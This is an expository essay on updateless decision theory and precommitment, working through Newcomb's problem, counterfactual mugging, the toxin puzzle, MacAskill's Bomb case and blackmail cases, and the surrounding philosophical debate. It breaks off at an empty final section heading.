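# Updateless decision theory and precommitment: feasibility, costs and risks for real agents

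## What updateless choice and precommitment are

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. On the usual view, the agent revises its probabilities based on what it has observed, then picks the act that now looks best. An updateless agent instead follows the general rule that looked best before it made those observations, even when they make some other act look better.

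Precommitment is more familiar than updateless choice. An agent precommits when it takes a step now that fixes a later choice or penalizes departing from it, such as putting savings into an account that stays locked until December. An updateless agent acts as if it had made every such commitment that would have been worth making, even though it never took a step to bind itself. This is hard for a person or a machine to do, and how hard depends on details that a few standard puzzles illustrate.

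### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives this as the traditional way to evaluate options. For an agent who values every dollar equally, a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads is worth $5. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before making a given set of observations. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy for one morning.

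Philosophers disagree about which probabilities belong in the average, and their main test case is Newcomb's problem. Nozick introduced it to the field in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing (the amounts given in Schmidtz and Wright's 2008 *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The being has put the million in only if it predicted that you would take the opaque box alone.

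Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. However likely you think it is that the million is there, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so a follower of CDT takes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that an act can be auspicious (a sign of good things) without being efficacious (a cause of them).

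The arguments have changed little since. According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, people who take one box tend to walk away rich, and defenders of taking both reply that the being has chosen to reward an irrational disposition. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

In their ordinary form, both theories are updateful, meaning that the agent chooses whatever looks best given everything it has observed so far. Whether to update is a separate question that requires a different puzzle.

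### Counterfactual mugging

Suppose Omega, a truthful and reliable predictor common in this literature, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. You learn these rules at the same time as the result, which is heads. You will never meet Omega again, and you must decide whether to pay the $100.

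| Policy | After heads | After tails | Value from the prior | Value once you have seen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Judged from the prior, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450. It is ex ante optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected utility under the prior. Once you have seen heads, you know you won't get the $1,000, and paying just costs you $100.

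The two ways of choosing are easy to write down. Let $o$ be the observation, $a$ an action, $\pi$ a policy and $U$ utility. The updateful rule, in its evidential form, is

$$a^*(o)=\arg\max_a\; E[\,U \mid o, a\,]$$

(a causal theorist puts the causal effects of $a$ where this formula conditions on $a$). The updateless rule is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\; E[\,U \mid \pi\,],\qquad \text{then do } \pi^*(o).$$

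The agent uses the observation only to look up which action the chosen policy prescribes, not in the second maximisation itself. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure as a calculation the agent can do before any input arrives. The agent works out the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, remembers the best one, and then only has to apply it.

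None of this amounts to ignoring evidence, though the name invites that reading. An umbrella policy is still sensitive to the forecast. The value of a policy splits into separate pieces,

$$E[\,U \mid \pi\,]=\sum_o P(o)\,E[\,U \mid o, \pi(o)\,],$$

provided that the policy does not affect how likely each observation is, and that what you get after one observation does not depend on what you would have done after another. When both conditions hold, you maximise the whole by maximising each piece, which is exactly what an updateful agent does. Counterfactual mugging breaks the second condition, because your payoff after tails depends on your conduct after heads.

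If Omega predicts correctly with probability $r$ whichever policy you have, paying is worth $500r − $50 and refusing is worth $500(1 − r), so judged from the prior, paying is better once $r$ exceeds 55%. The prior matters more than Omega's accuracy. In a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009), the post that introduced the problem, a reader imagined "No-mega", who rewards only people who would have refused Omega. Let $p$ be the chance of meeting No-mega instead, with a reward of $1,000. If Omega predicts perfectly, paying is worth $450(1 − p) and refusing is worth $1,000p, so refusing is better once $p$ exceeds 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent therefore pays only if it assigns beings like Omega a sufficiently higher prior probability than their opposites.

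Followers of CDT and EDT can see the merit of the paying policy, at least if someone asks them early enough. According to the LessWrong forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), a CDT agent would bind itself to pay if it got the offer before Omega examined it, since the binding would then help cause the prediction. After the examination it declines, even with the coin still in the air. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction and accepts at any time until it sees heads. Both are dynamically inconsistent: there are commitments they would strictly prefer to make in advance and would not carry out when the moment came. (An agent of either kind may pay after all if it suspects that it is itself the simulation Omega is running in order to make the prediction.)

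### Parfit's hitchhiker

A second puzzle, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure in a more ordinary setting. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, you are in the desert, close to dying of thirst, with no money on you. A driver who is a near-perfect predictor of your behaviour will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. Once you are there, he cannot force you to pay. An updateful agent that cares only about its own money and survival would keep the $1,000, since the rescue is over and nothing can undo it. The driver would have foreseen this, so such an agent tends to die in the desert. The policy breaks the first condition above because whether you ever observe the city depends on what you would do there. Paying also feels less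 strange than it does with Omega, perhaps because you have actually received the benefit.

### Why an agent would want to bind itself

Three different things can make a person want to tie their own hands, and arguments about precommitment go wrong when they run them together.

A person's tastes can change over time. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, supposed that people weight a future pleasure by how far off it is, and asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a spending plan will keep confirming it. They will do so only if the weight shrinks at a constant rate, as $k^t$ for some fixed $k$. Under any other pattern, the relative weight of two dates shifts as they come nearer. Suppose someone weights money by one over the delay, so that $100 in one week is as good to them as $200 in two. A year ahead, they value the larger, later sum nearly twice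 as much. In the final week before the smaller payment is due, they prefer the smaller one, even though they have learned nothing new.

Information can also change while preferences stay the same. Shefrin (2025), reviewing economic models of dynamic inconsistency, discusses procrastination alongside another kind of reversal, in which people plan which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold. Counterfactual mugging is a pure example, because you want money throughout and learn only how a coin fell. One of Nesov's readers offered a more everyday case. A lottery promoter calls at your home with two tickets left, one of them good for $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour spends $100 on your behalf and picks the wrong one. The ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it, but it is worth nothing when he asks you to repay him. Most of us would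 repay him, though, as another reader pointed out, doing so also helps maintain the friendship, and paying Omega brings no such benefit.

Finally, other people respond to what they expect you to do. In the LessWrong article's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If he steals anyway, carrying out the threat only costs her more. Standard game theory therefore treats the threat as empty, because it admits only strategies that each player would still want to follow at every later point in the game. Yet if Bob knew that Alice follows through on her threats, he would not steal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example in which the agent is the one being threatened. A blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the victim pays $100 million within a day, but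 releases it only when confident that the victim will pay. A victim who follows CDT pays once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million, but the blackmailer never releases the virus against a victim whose policy is to refuse.

Updateless theory concerns information and the responses of others. It does not address changing tastes, because it compares policies by a single utility function, and in Strotz's cases that function changes. A smoker who hands a deposit to a friend therefore shows that people bind themselves against temptation, but not that anyone would pay Omega.

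### Ways of committing

Strotz saw two responses for people who expect to abandon their plans. They can precommit, "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty" for a future self who misbehaves. Or they can give up on the best plan and choose the best of the plans they will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. The examples of precommitment are everyday ones: insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, marriage "for the sake of 'settling down'", and Strotz's own habit of drawing an academic salary over twelve months instead of nine and forgoing the interest. Strotz thought risk kept people from precommitting more often. People who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will make sacrifices to keep options open as well as to close them.

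All of these are external commitments, which work through something outside the mind, such as a contract, a deposit or a machine. An internal commitment works through resolve, habit or self-modification alone. The difference matters in Nesov's problem. If you had known of Omega's game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you failed to hand over the $100, and then even an updateful agent would pay. But you hear of the game only after the toss, so only what Nesov calls "your ritual of cognition" determines whether you pay.

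The post on commitment proposes resolving once, now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, even in situations you have never thought of. The post compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, which sometimes works, and grants that how well such a resolution would hold when the stakes are life and death is an empirical question. Keeping the resolution might be easier for a computer program, if it could rewrite the part of itself that makes choices.

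Philosophers sort agents by how they handle a plan that their later selves may not want to carry out. A common example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is Ulysses approaching the island of the sirens. He would most like to sail past unbound. A naive Ulysses assumes he can, hears the song and stays for good. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts what his later self will want and has the crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. Resolute choice means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even though another act now looks better. This does not fit Ulysses well, because the song changes what he wants, and defenders of resolute choice have other cases in mind.

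Counterfactual mugging shows how these agents differ if they learn about the game beforehand and a lawyer offers them, for $20, a contract that forces them to pay after heads. A naive agent intends to pay, so it doesn't buy the contract, but it refuses when the coin lands heads. Because Omega predicts what the agent will do, not what it intends, the agent also gets nothing after tails, and its expected gain is $0. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse, so it buys the contract and has an expected gain of $430. A resolute agent pays when asked without a contract, so it saves the fee and has an expected gain of $450.

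An updateless agent also expects $450, but unlike a resolute agent, it doesn't need a plan that it actually adopted. In Nesov's version nobody had adopted any plan, and the updateless agent pays anyway because paying belongs to the policy it would have chosen. This is a stronger demand, and it invites the doubt that a plan nobody made can bind anyone. Resolute choice can partly avoid that doubt, but many decision theorists find even ordinary resoluteness confused. The encyclopedia's discussion assumes sophisticated choice throughout, on the ground that if you care about keeping your commitments, your preferences should already reflect that.

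### Where the idea came from

These ideas come from several fields whose members did not always read one another's work. In economics, Strotz studied how people bind themselves against their own tastes. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) examined how they bind themselves against other people, and argued that a bargainer who visibly gives up the freedom to retreat can force the other side to give way. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Californian physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and it reached philosophy by chance when Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party.

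Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book, mainly to justify preferences about risk that violate one of the axioms of expected utility. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, and Soares and Fallenstein name him as the forerunner of the updateless approach. They also point to a 2004 paper in which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem, and to a similar decision procedure that Christopher Meacham published in 2010. One of Nesov's readers noted that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described much the same puzzle in 2007 and credited it to someone named Korff.

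Wei Dai (2009) proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in August of that year. Dai was partly guessing at the contents of a "timeless" decision theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had discussed but not yet published. The proposal treats the agent as a program, S, which receives a string containing all its memories and sense data and returns a string as its decision. The world is a larger program that calls S, or that contains something whose output depends on what S would return. The agent considers how the programs it cares about would run if S returned each possible output on that input, and picks the output whose results it prefers.

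The agent never discards a possibility because an observation has ruled it out. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, which moved Nesov's request for money from tails to heads, the heads branch calls S on the input "heads" and the tails branch calls Omega's prediction of S on that same input. One output therefore determines what happens in both branches, and the agent pays. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw five red and five white balls from an urn and must state, before each draw, the probability that the ball will be red. The best output is the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, which is also the Bayesian answer, so a good policy can produce the same results as updating when updating is useful.

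Dai later revised the theory so that the agent selects a whole policy rather than a single output. In the original post, Dai acknowledged that the theory was incomplete. An agent that has not finished computing S must reason about what would follow from each output S might return, and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that could do this. Five years later, Soares and Fallenstein reported that no fully satisfactory account of such reasoning existed.

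## Thought experiments on whether following through is rational

The best plan you can adopt now may later require an act that does you no good. Philosophers disagree about whether carrying out such an act is rational, and have argued the point mostly through thought experiments.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined a billionaire who sets a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you will have either received it or not before the afternoon.

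You would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars, but the money depends only on whether you intend tonight to drink it. So you plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, but then you realize that someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. An external commitment would solve the problem, such as hiring a hitman to enforce the plan or signing away all your assets to the political party you like least if you fail to drink. The billionaire's contract rules these out, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, which leaves internal commitment. Kavka thought this would fail, or at least be extremely difficult, because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, and you will have no reason to drink. In his view, you can't intend something just because the intention would benefit you, and the same is true of belief.

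Kavka allowed for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, but stipulated that you are not one of them. They are close to what updateless theorists have in mind, so it matters what prevents everyone else from forming the intention. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller, 2019) reviews the proposed explanations. Kavka's own was that you cannot intend to do what you believe you will have no good reason to do. The philosopher Alfred Mele replied with the case of Ted, who is cursed to drink any toxin he comes across. Ted controls only whether he drinks it intentionally, and his intentions persist until he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. The billionaire's offer gives him an excellent reason to form the intention, and tomorrow he will have no reason to drop it, since he will drink either way. Ted therefore gets the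 million without ever having a good reason to drink.

Mele concluded that the rest of us fail to form the intention because we are convinced we won't even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller attributes this conviction to our belief that we will have no motive tomorrow that could explain our drinking. On both accounts, our beliefs about our own future psychology prevent us from forming the intention. An agent with good reason to expect its resolutions to motivate it tomorrow could form the intention and collect the money.

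### Defences of following through

Gauthier and McClennen are the most prominent dissenters from the view that an ordinary rational person cannot win the million. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues from a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. Your crops ripen next week and your neighbour's a week later, and you would each do better harvesting together than alone. Your neighbour will help you only if he expects your help in return, and he is likely to notice if you lie, because he judges sincerity well and you lie badly. You are about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so your reputation doesn't matter to you, and you don't care about him. Once your own crops are in, helping him would take work and gain you nothing. If you judge each act by its consequences from that moment on, you know you won't help, so you can't sincerely say that you will, and you harvest alone.

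Gauthier's remedy is to base your reasons for acting on whole courses of action. The best course you can choose is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it. Giving the assurance and breaking it would be better, but you can't choose that combination, because being sincere requires intending to honour what you say. Your reason for helping is therefore that it is part of the best course you can choose. Gauthier argues that if this reason outweighs the cost of helping when you give the assurance, it should still do so a week later, because otherwise you would foresee the change and your assurance would not be sincere. According to Rudy-Hiller, Gauthier treats the toxin case in the same way, arguing that once you form the intention, you have a reason to drink, because drinking is part of the best course available to you.

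Gauthier's position rests on the view that being rational doesn't limit what you can do, as a lack of strength or talent might. On this view, a rational person chooses among possible acts on the basis of reasons. Gauthier counts it against a theory if people who successfully act on the reasons it gives them must expect to do worse by their own standards. But Gauthier concedes that no theory can avoid this entirely, because people deliberate from changing points in time.

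In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) makes a similar complaint about rules. Under the standard theory, people can treat a rule only as a maxim, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome. The $20 contract in the last section is a small example, because the sophisticated agent has to buy it and the resolute agent doesn't. Both philosophers assume that a way of choosing should be judged by how well people do when they use it, which their main critic denied.

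### Parfit on rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) agreed with Gauthier that some dispositions are worth acquiring, but denied that this makes it rational to act on them. Suppose you share a desert island with a man who always carries out his threats, and each of you can read the other's character. He plans to make you his slave by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. Your only protection is to become someone who ignores threats, and you manage it. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut.

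Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make your life go better. He accepted that you should therefore refuse the coconut and die. He later added that you must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition did make your life go better. Parfit then changed the story. The disposition saved your life some time ago, so acquiring it was a gain overall, but a rescue party has just landed, and giving up the coconut would now leave you free. On the revised principle you should still refuse. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be making your life go better when you act. You could then give up the coconut and avoid the bomb, but the farmer would no longer have to follow through either, because he has nothing to gain from being trustworthy once his crops are in.

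An updateless agent takes the position Gauthier first defended, with its prior in place of the reasonable belief. If lapses are rare enough, ignoring threats is the optimal policy ex ante, so the agent ignores a deadly threat made over a coconut and is killed.

Another of Parfit's cases is less damaging to updateless theory than to Gauthier. A robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe, and you rationally take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, so that threats are useless. While drugged, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them, although the robber already knows you are drugged and the burning gains you nothing. Gauthier has to call the burning rational because it comes from a disposition that was worth having. An updateless agent compares policies action by action, so it would still refuse to open the safe but would not burn the manuscripts.

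Parfit also reported the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's argument that a new theory of rationality is true because self-interest gives us reason to adopt it. If the original self-interest theory is true, its rival is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, the fact that it favours adopting the rival is no evidence for the rival. The same objection applies to arguing for updateless theory on the ground that a follower of CDT would want to become updateless. This shows that the CDT agent has a reason to change, but CDT could still be correct.

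Parfit and Gauthier hardly disagree about what to do in advance, since on either view you should acquire the useful disposition if you can. They disagree about whether to call the act that follows rational. This has one practical consequence, because it may be hard to become disposed to do something you regard as irrational. Parfit allowed that it might then be in your interest to believe that the act is rational, but pointed out that people can't easily acquire a belief just because it would be useful.

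### Judging acts and plans by the same standard

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines arguments for resolute choice. One of her examples is saving for retirement. Each month you would rather spend a little now and leave the saving to your later selves, yet you always prefer that all of them save rather than none. Some of the arguments are based on the idea that it is rational not to reopen a settled question. Others are based on the benefits of a deliberative procedure that sometimes has you act against your preferences.

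If these arguments work, paying to penalise your own alternatives may be a "needlessly roundabout route". You would need such devices only to make up for irrational irresolution. Andreou also points out that a suitable device can be hard to find and that a procrastinator may put off looking for one.

Her most useful suggestion for the dispute with Parfit is that we should evaluate acts and procedures in the same way, either both as wholes or both moment by moment. If we do this, she thinks, the conflict between a good procedure and a bad act disappears. Parfit instead judged the disposition by everything it brings and the refusal of the coconut by what happens next. But her suggestion leaves open which way of evaluating should guide someone choosing now. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, states the difficulty for a drinker with a policy of one glass. If what is rational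 depends on how you rank your options when you act, as people commonly assume, it is puzzling how keeping to the policy could be rational when you would now rather have another glass. Bratman asks why the present ranking should always have priority. But in *Rational Planning Agency* he also holds that the usefulness of being a planner does not fully explain why you should stick to a plan in a particular case.

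Choosing whole plans is not always an advantage, either. *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (Schwarz, 2021) describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an opaque box holds $100 if an infallible predictor expects you to take only that box. The other box is empty. You can also decide by tossing a coin, whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. You then bet on whether the prediction matched what you did. Betting on a match wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on a mismatch wins $75 or loses $25.

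A follower of one version of CDT who makes these choices one at a time takes one box, bets on a match and gets $125. If the same agent must choose a complete plan at the start, it cannot settle on that one, because with the $100 already in place, taking both boxes and betting on a mismatch would pay $175. But an agent that settled on this second plan would find the opaque box empty and lose $25. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet on a mismatch, which pays $75 on average. Being able to bind its later choice therefore leaves this agent $50 worse off. The problem is that it evaluates plans causally. An agent that ranked plans by how good it would be to learn that it had chosen them would choose the $125 plan from the start.

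### Each moment's self as a separate agent

All these defences assume that the same agent makes the plan and carries it out. The philosopher Brian Hedden rejected that assumption in his 2015 account of time-slice rationality. DiGiovanni, a sceptic about updateless theory, uses Hedden's account to explain what is wrong with following through. On this view, you now and you an hour from now are different decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. The earlier one affects what is rational for the later one only as another person might if the two had to coordinate. Their combined choices may be certain to leave them worse off by the values they share, but neither has been irrational, because neither chose the whole sequence.

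DiGiovanni applies this to transparent Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see inside both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million only if the predictor expected you to take that box alone. Judged from the prior, taking only the second box whatever you see is still by far the better policy. But once you have looked, taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the second box contains, and it no longer gives you evidence that the second box is empty, because you already know what is in it. Followers of both CDT and EDT therefore take both boxes, and they usually find the second one empty.

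Suppose you think the problem through the day before and decide to take one box. DiGiovanni grants that if you can really bind your later self to that decision, you should, but ordinary reasoning about consequences already recommends doing so, and you don't need a special theory. Merely intending to take one box doesn't bind your later self or oblige it to comply, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. You also can't count on your later self to see that taking one box is rational, because whether it is rational is the point in dispute. Taking one box is the best policy from the standpoint of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes, but your later self will know.

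People carry out intentions all the time, but DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, or the intention itself already settles what happens. When we do push our later selves into something, we have help. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to train than to go home, and someone tempted to tell a friend's secret would have to go against their conscience. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine working up a similar reluctance to pick up $1,000 in plain view.

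This leads to the objection that people mistake intentions for commitments. Suppose the predictor looks only at what you would do on seeing the million. You sincerely resolve to take one box, but you would take both if the million were there, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. If you then stick to your resolution when you see the empty box, you get nothing. You would have received $1 million with a firm commitment and $1,000 with no commitment. DiGiovanni agrees that convincing yourself of updateless theory beforehand might be reasonable, but worries that people who only think they have committed will accept the losses without getting the benefit.

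The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues the opposite using Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, you would gladly rig up a bomb to take off your arm if you failed to pay in the city, so he asks why you wouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies by imagining that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless and demands that she burn $5. Nobody, on this view, would ask why she doesn't just burn it. The reply works only if your relation to your later self is roughly like your relation to your mother, which Gauthier and Andreou deny.

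### Bomb

The best-known recent case targets functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless theory that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory*. FDT is the view that you should choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor's model of you. Its followers take one box in transparent Newcomb. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objected that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act that brings the most when you know for certain what each act will bring.

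In MacAskill's example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would choose, and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

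The result depends on what the simulated you saw, as Wei Dai pointed out in the comments. If it saw no bomb, it took Left, and the bomb is in front of you only because the predictor made a mistake. What you would do on seeing a bomb did not affect her prediction, so even an updateless agent takes Right. The troubling result arises only if she predicts what you would do on seeing the bomb. Let $D$ be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death.

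| What you would do on seeing the bomb | If the predictor is right | If she is wrong | Expected cost from the prior | Cost once you see the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, cost $0 | You burn, cost $D$ | $D/10^{24}$ | $D$ |
| Take Right | Bomb, cost $100 | No bomb, cost $0 | About $100 | $100 |

Judged from the prior, taking Left is the better policy unless burning is as bad for you as losing $100 trillion trillion. If burning is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy's expected cost is a trillionth of a dollar. Once you see the bomb, those odds no longer describe your situation, because taking Left will now burn you to death and you can avoid that by paying $100.

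The verdict also depends on an error rate that nobody could have good reason to believe. If the predictor errs with probability $q$, and $D$ is the dollar equivalent of the harm of burning to death, the policy of taking Left is better only when $qD < (1-q)\times \$100$. At one error in a hundred, $D$ must be below $9,900, and at one in a million, below about $100 million. Most people would presumably put $D$ above both figures, so an updateless agent with their values would take Right with any predictor they could plausibly meet.

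Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, defended taking Left in the comments on MacAskill's critique. Demski compared the objection to that of a gambler who loses a bet that was a trillion trillion to one in his favour, then calls the bet foolish because he now knows how the dice fell. On this view, a decision problem needs some account of how agents come to be in it, and agents should be judged by how they do across that whole process. MacAskill's description includes such an account, because it gives the predictor's failure rate.

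MacAskill had a simpler objection to judging by the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. Judging by the prior seems to recommend avocado. Demski convincingly answers that the best policy from the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. But that answer doesn't help with Bomb, where the best policy requires you to do what you will like least. The gambler comparison is also incomplete, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while you can still take Right.

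### Blackmail and the measure of success

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, had already criticised this way of choosing in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are sure you will never be in this position again. A follower of FDT refuses, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because you are already facing the threat and can no longer avoid it. But he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises".

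Yudkowsky and Soares think they can resolve this impasse by arguing that followers of FDT get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how you compare outcomes. Among people who are already facing blackmail, those who pay do far better. People who refuse may do better over a lifetime because they are blackmailed less often, but even this depends on their environment, since someone might set out to punish followers of FDT.

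In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist in misery than not at all. So, following FDT, you have children and live a worse life than a follower of CDT would. No earlier self could have wanted to commit you to this choice, because you did not exist before your father made his. DiGiovanni has the same worry about uses of updateless reasoning in which nobody was ever in a position to make the commitment.

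A reader of Schwarz's post objected that a person who refuses never receives the threat if the predictor is perfect, and receives it so rarely if the predictor is imperfect that refusing still does better on average. Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average but denied that this is the right test. He preferred to compare how people do across many decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them, though he admitted that he couldn't prove this test was better. Another defender of FDT suggested that you might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that your decision determines whether you are. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

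Schwarz also offers another explanation for why refusing blackmail can seem sensible. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit has an ordinary reason to refuse, because he cares about more than money and reputation. Schwarz thinks that in a world like ours, a CDT agent with the right concern for pride and for other people would be a successful design, since it would turn down blackmail and cooperate with others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but such problems practically never arise. People who carry out a costly plan may therefore simply want something that an outside observer has left out of the calculation.

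### Caring about one's actual situation

Dai thinks Bomb exposes a difficulty in applying updateless theory to humans. If the predictor's simulation of you also sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. A selfish person might then take Right, reasoning that Left will burn her if she is real, and that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her because she will cease to exist as soon as she makes it.

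An updateless agent can't reason this way, because its utility function ranks whole world histories without marking anyone in them as "me". In effect, it has to be altruistic towards its copies. People plausibly do care especially about the self who is here now, and if that is legitimate, their reluctance to take Left isn't a mistake in reasoning. Dai thinks the difficulty matters less for AI systems, since their designers have no obvious reason to give them such values.

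Another commenter replied that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but the selfish person could answer that she hadn't bound herself and that, given her values, it was now rational to take Right. Dai had no reply unless someone could show that such values are wrong. The explanation doesn't cover every case, since the predictor might forecast your choice without creating anyone who could wonder whether she was the simulation. Even then, a person who cares specially about her actual situation could ignore what would have happened if the predictor had expected something else.

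### Updateless choice as a theory of commitment

Schmied, whose post on commitment was cited in the last section, suggests that the two sides have been answering different questions. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, while a separate commitment theory would study "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". A follower of CDT could then follow all of FDT's practical advice by making Schmied's single general resolution, without having to believe that burning to death is a rational choice.

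Schmied tests the idea on a clearer version of Bomb, in which the prediction is explicitly about what you would do on seeing the bomb, and taking Right means spending a few hours cleaning up glitter. The character panics, works out the policy his past self would have chosen, and realises that the prediction was a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. He reaches for Right but can't take it. He takes Left out of loyalty to his past self, a motive that is easier to understand than a belief that he can influence a prediction made long ago. Schmied believes that a real person could make such a commitment.

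The proposal settles less than it appears to. Parfit already held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. MacAskill recommends a similar view, which he calls global CDT, on which we judge acts by their effects and separately judge characters and rules by theirs. Most people in this dispute can agree that, before the predictor examines you, you should become the sort of person who takes Left if you can. Talk of rationality had obscured this useful agreement.

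The disagreement returns with a person who never made the commitment and first hears of Omega after the coin has landed heads. A commitment theorist must either let this person refuse, which an updateless agent would not do, or explain how a commitment she never made can bind her. The disagreement also returns with a person who did commit and finds that she can still reach for Right. If her commitment makes her physically unable to take it, she has no choice to evaluate. If she can take it, we still have to ask whether she should, and describing the problem in terms of commitment doesn't settle that. Schmied does not prefer the commitment framing either, and thinks it fails because nobody can avoid the underlying metaphysics.

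Some critics try to settle the question by definition. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) holds that decision theories concern which decisions are wise, and that questions about desirable dispositions or how to program an AI belong elsewhere. A defender of FDT replied that you are welcome to "define your way to victory". The definition separates the questions, but it gives Gauthier no reason to accept that a wise decision is one that looks best at the moment of acting.

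### What the cases can establish

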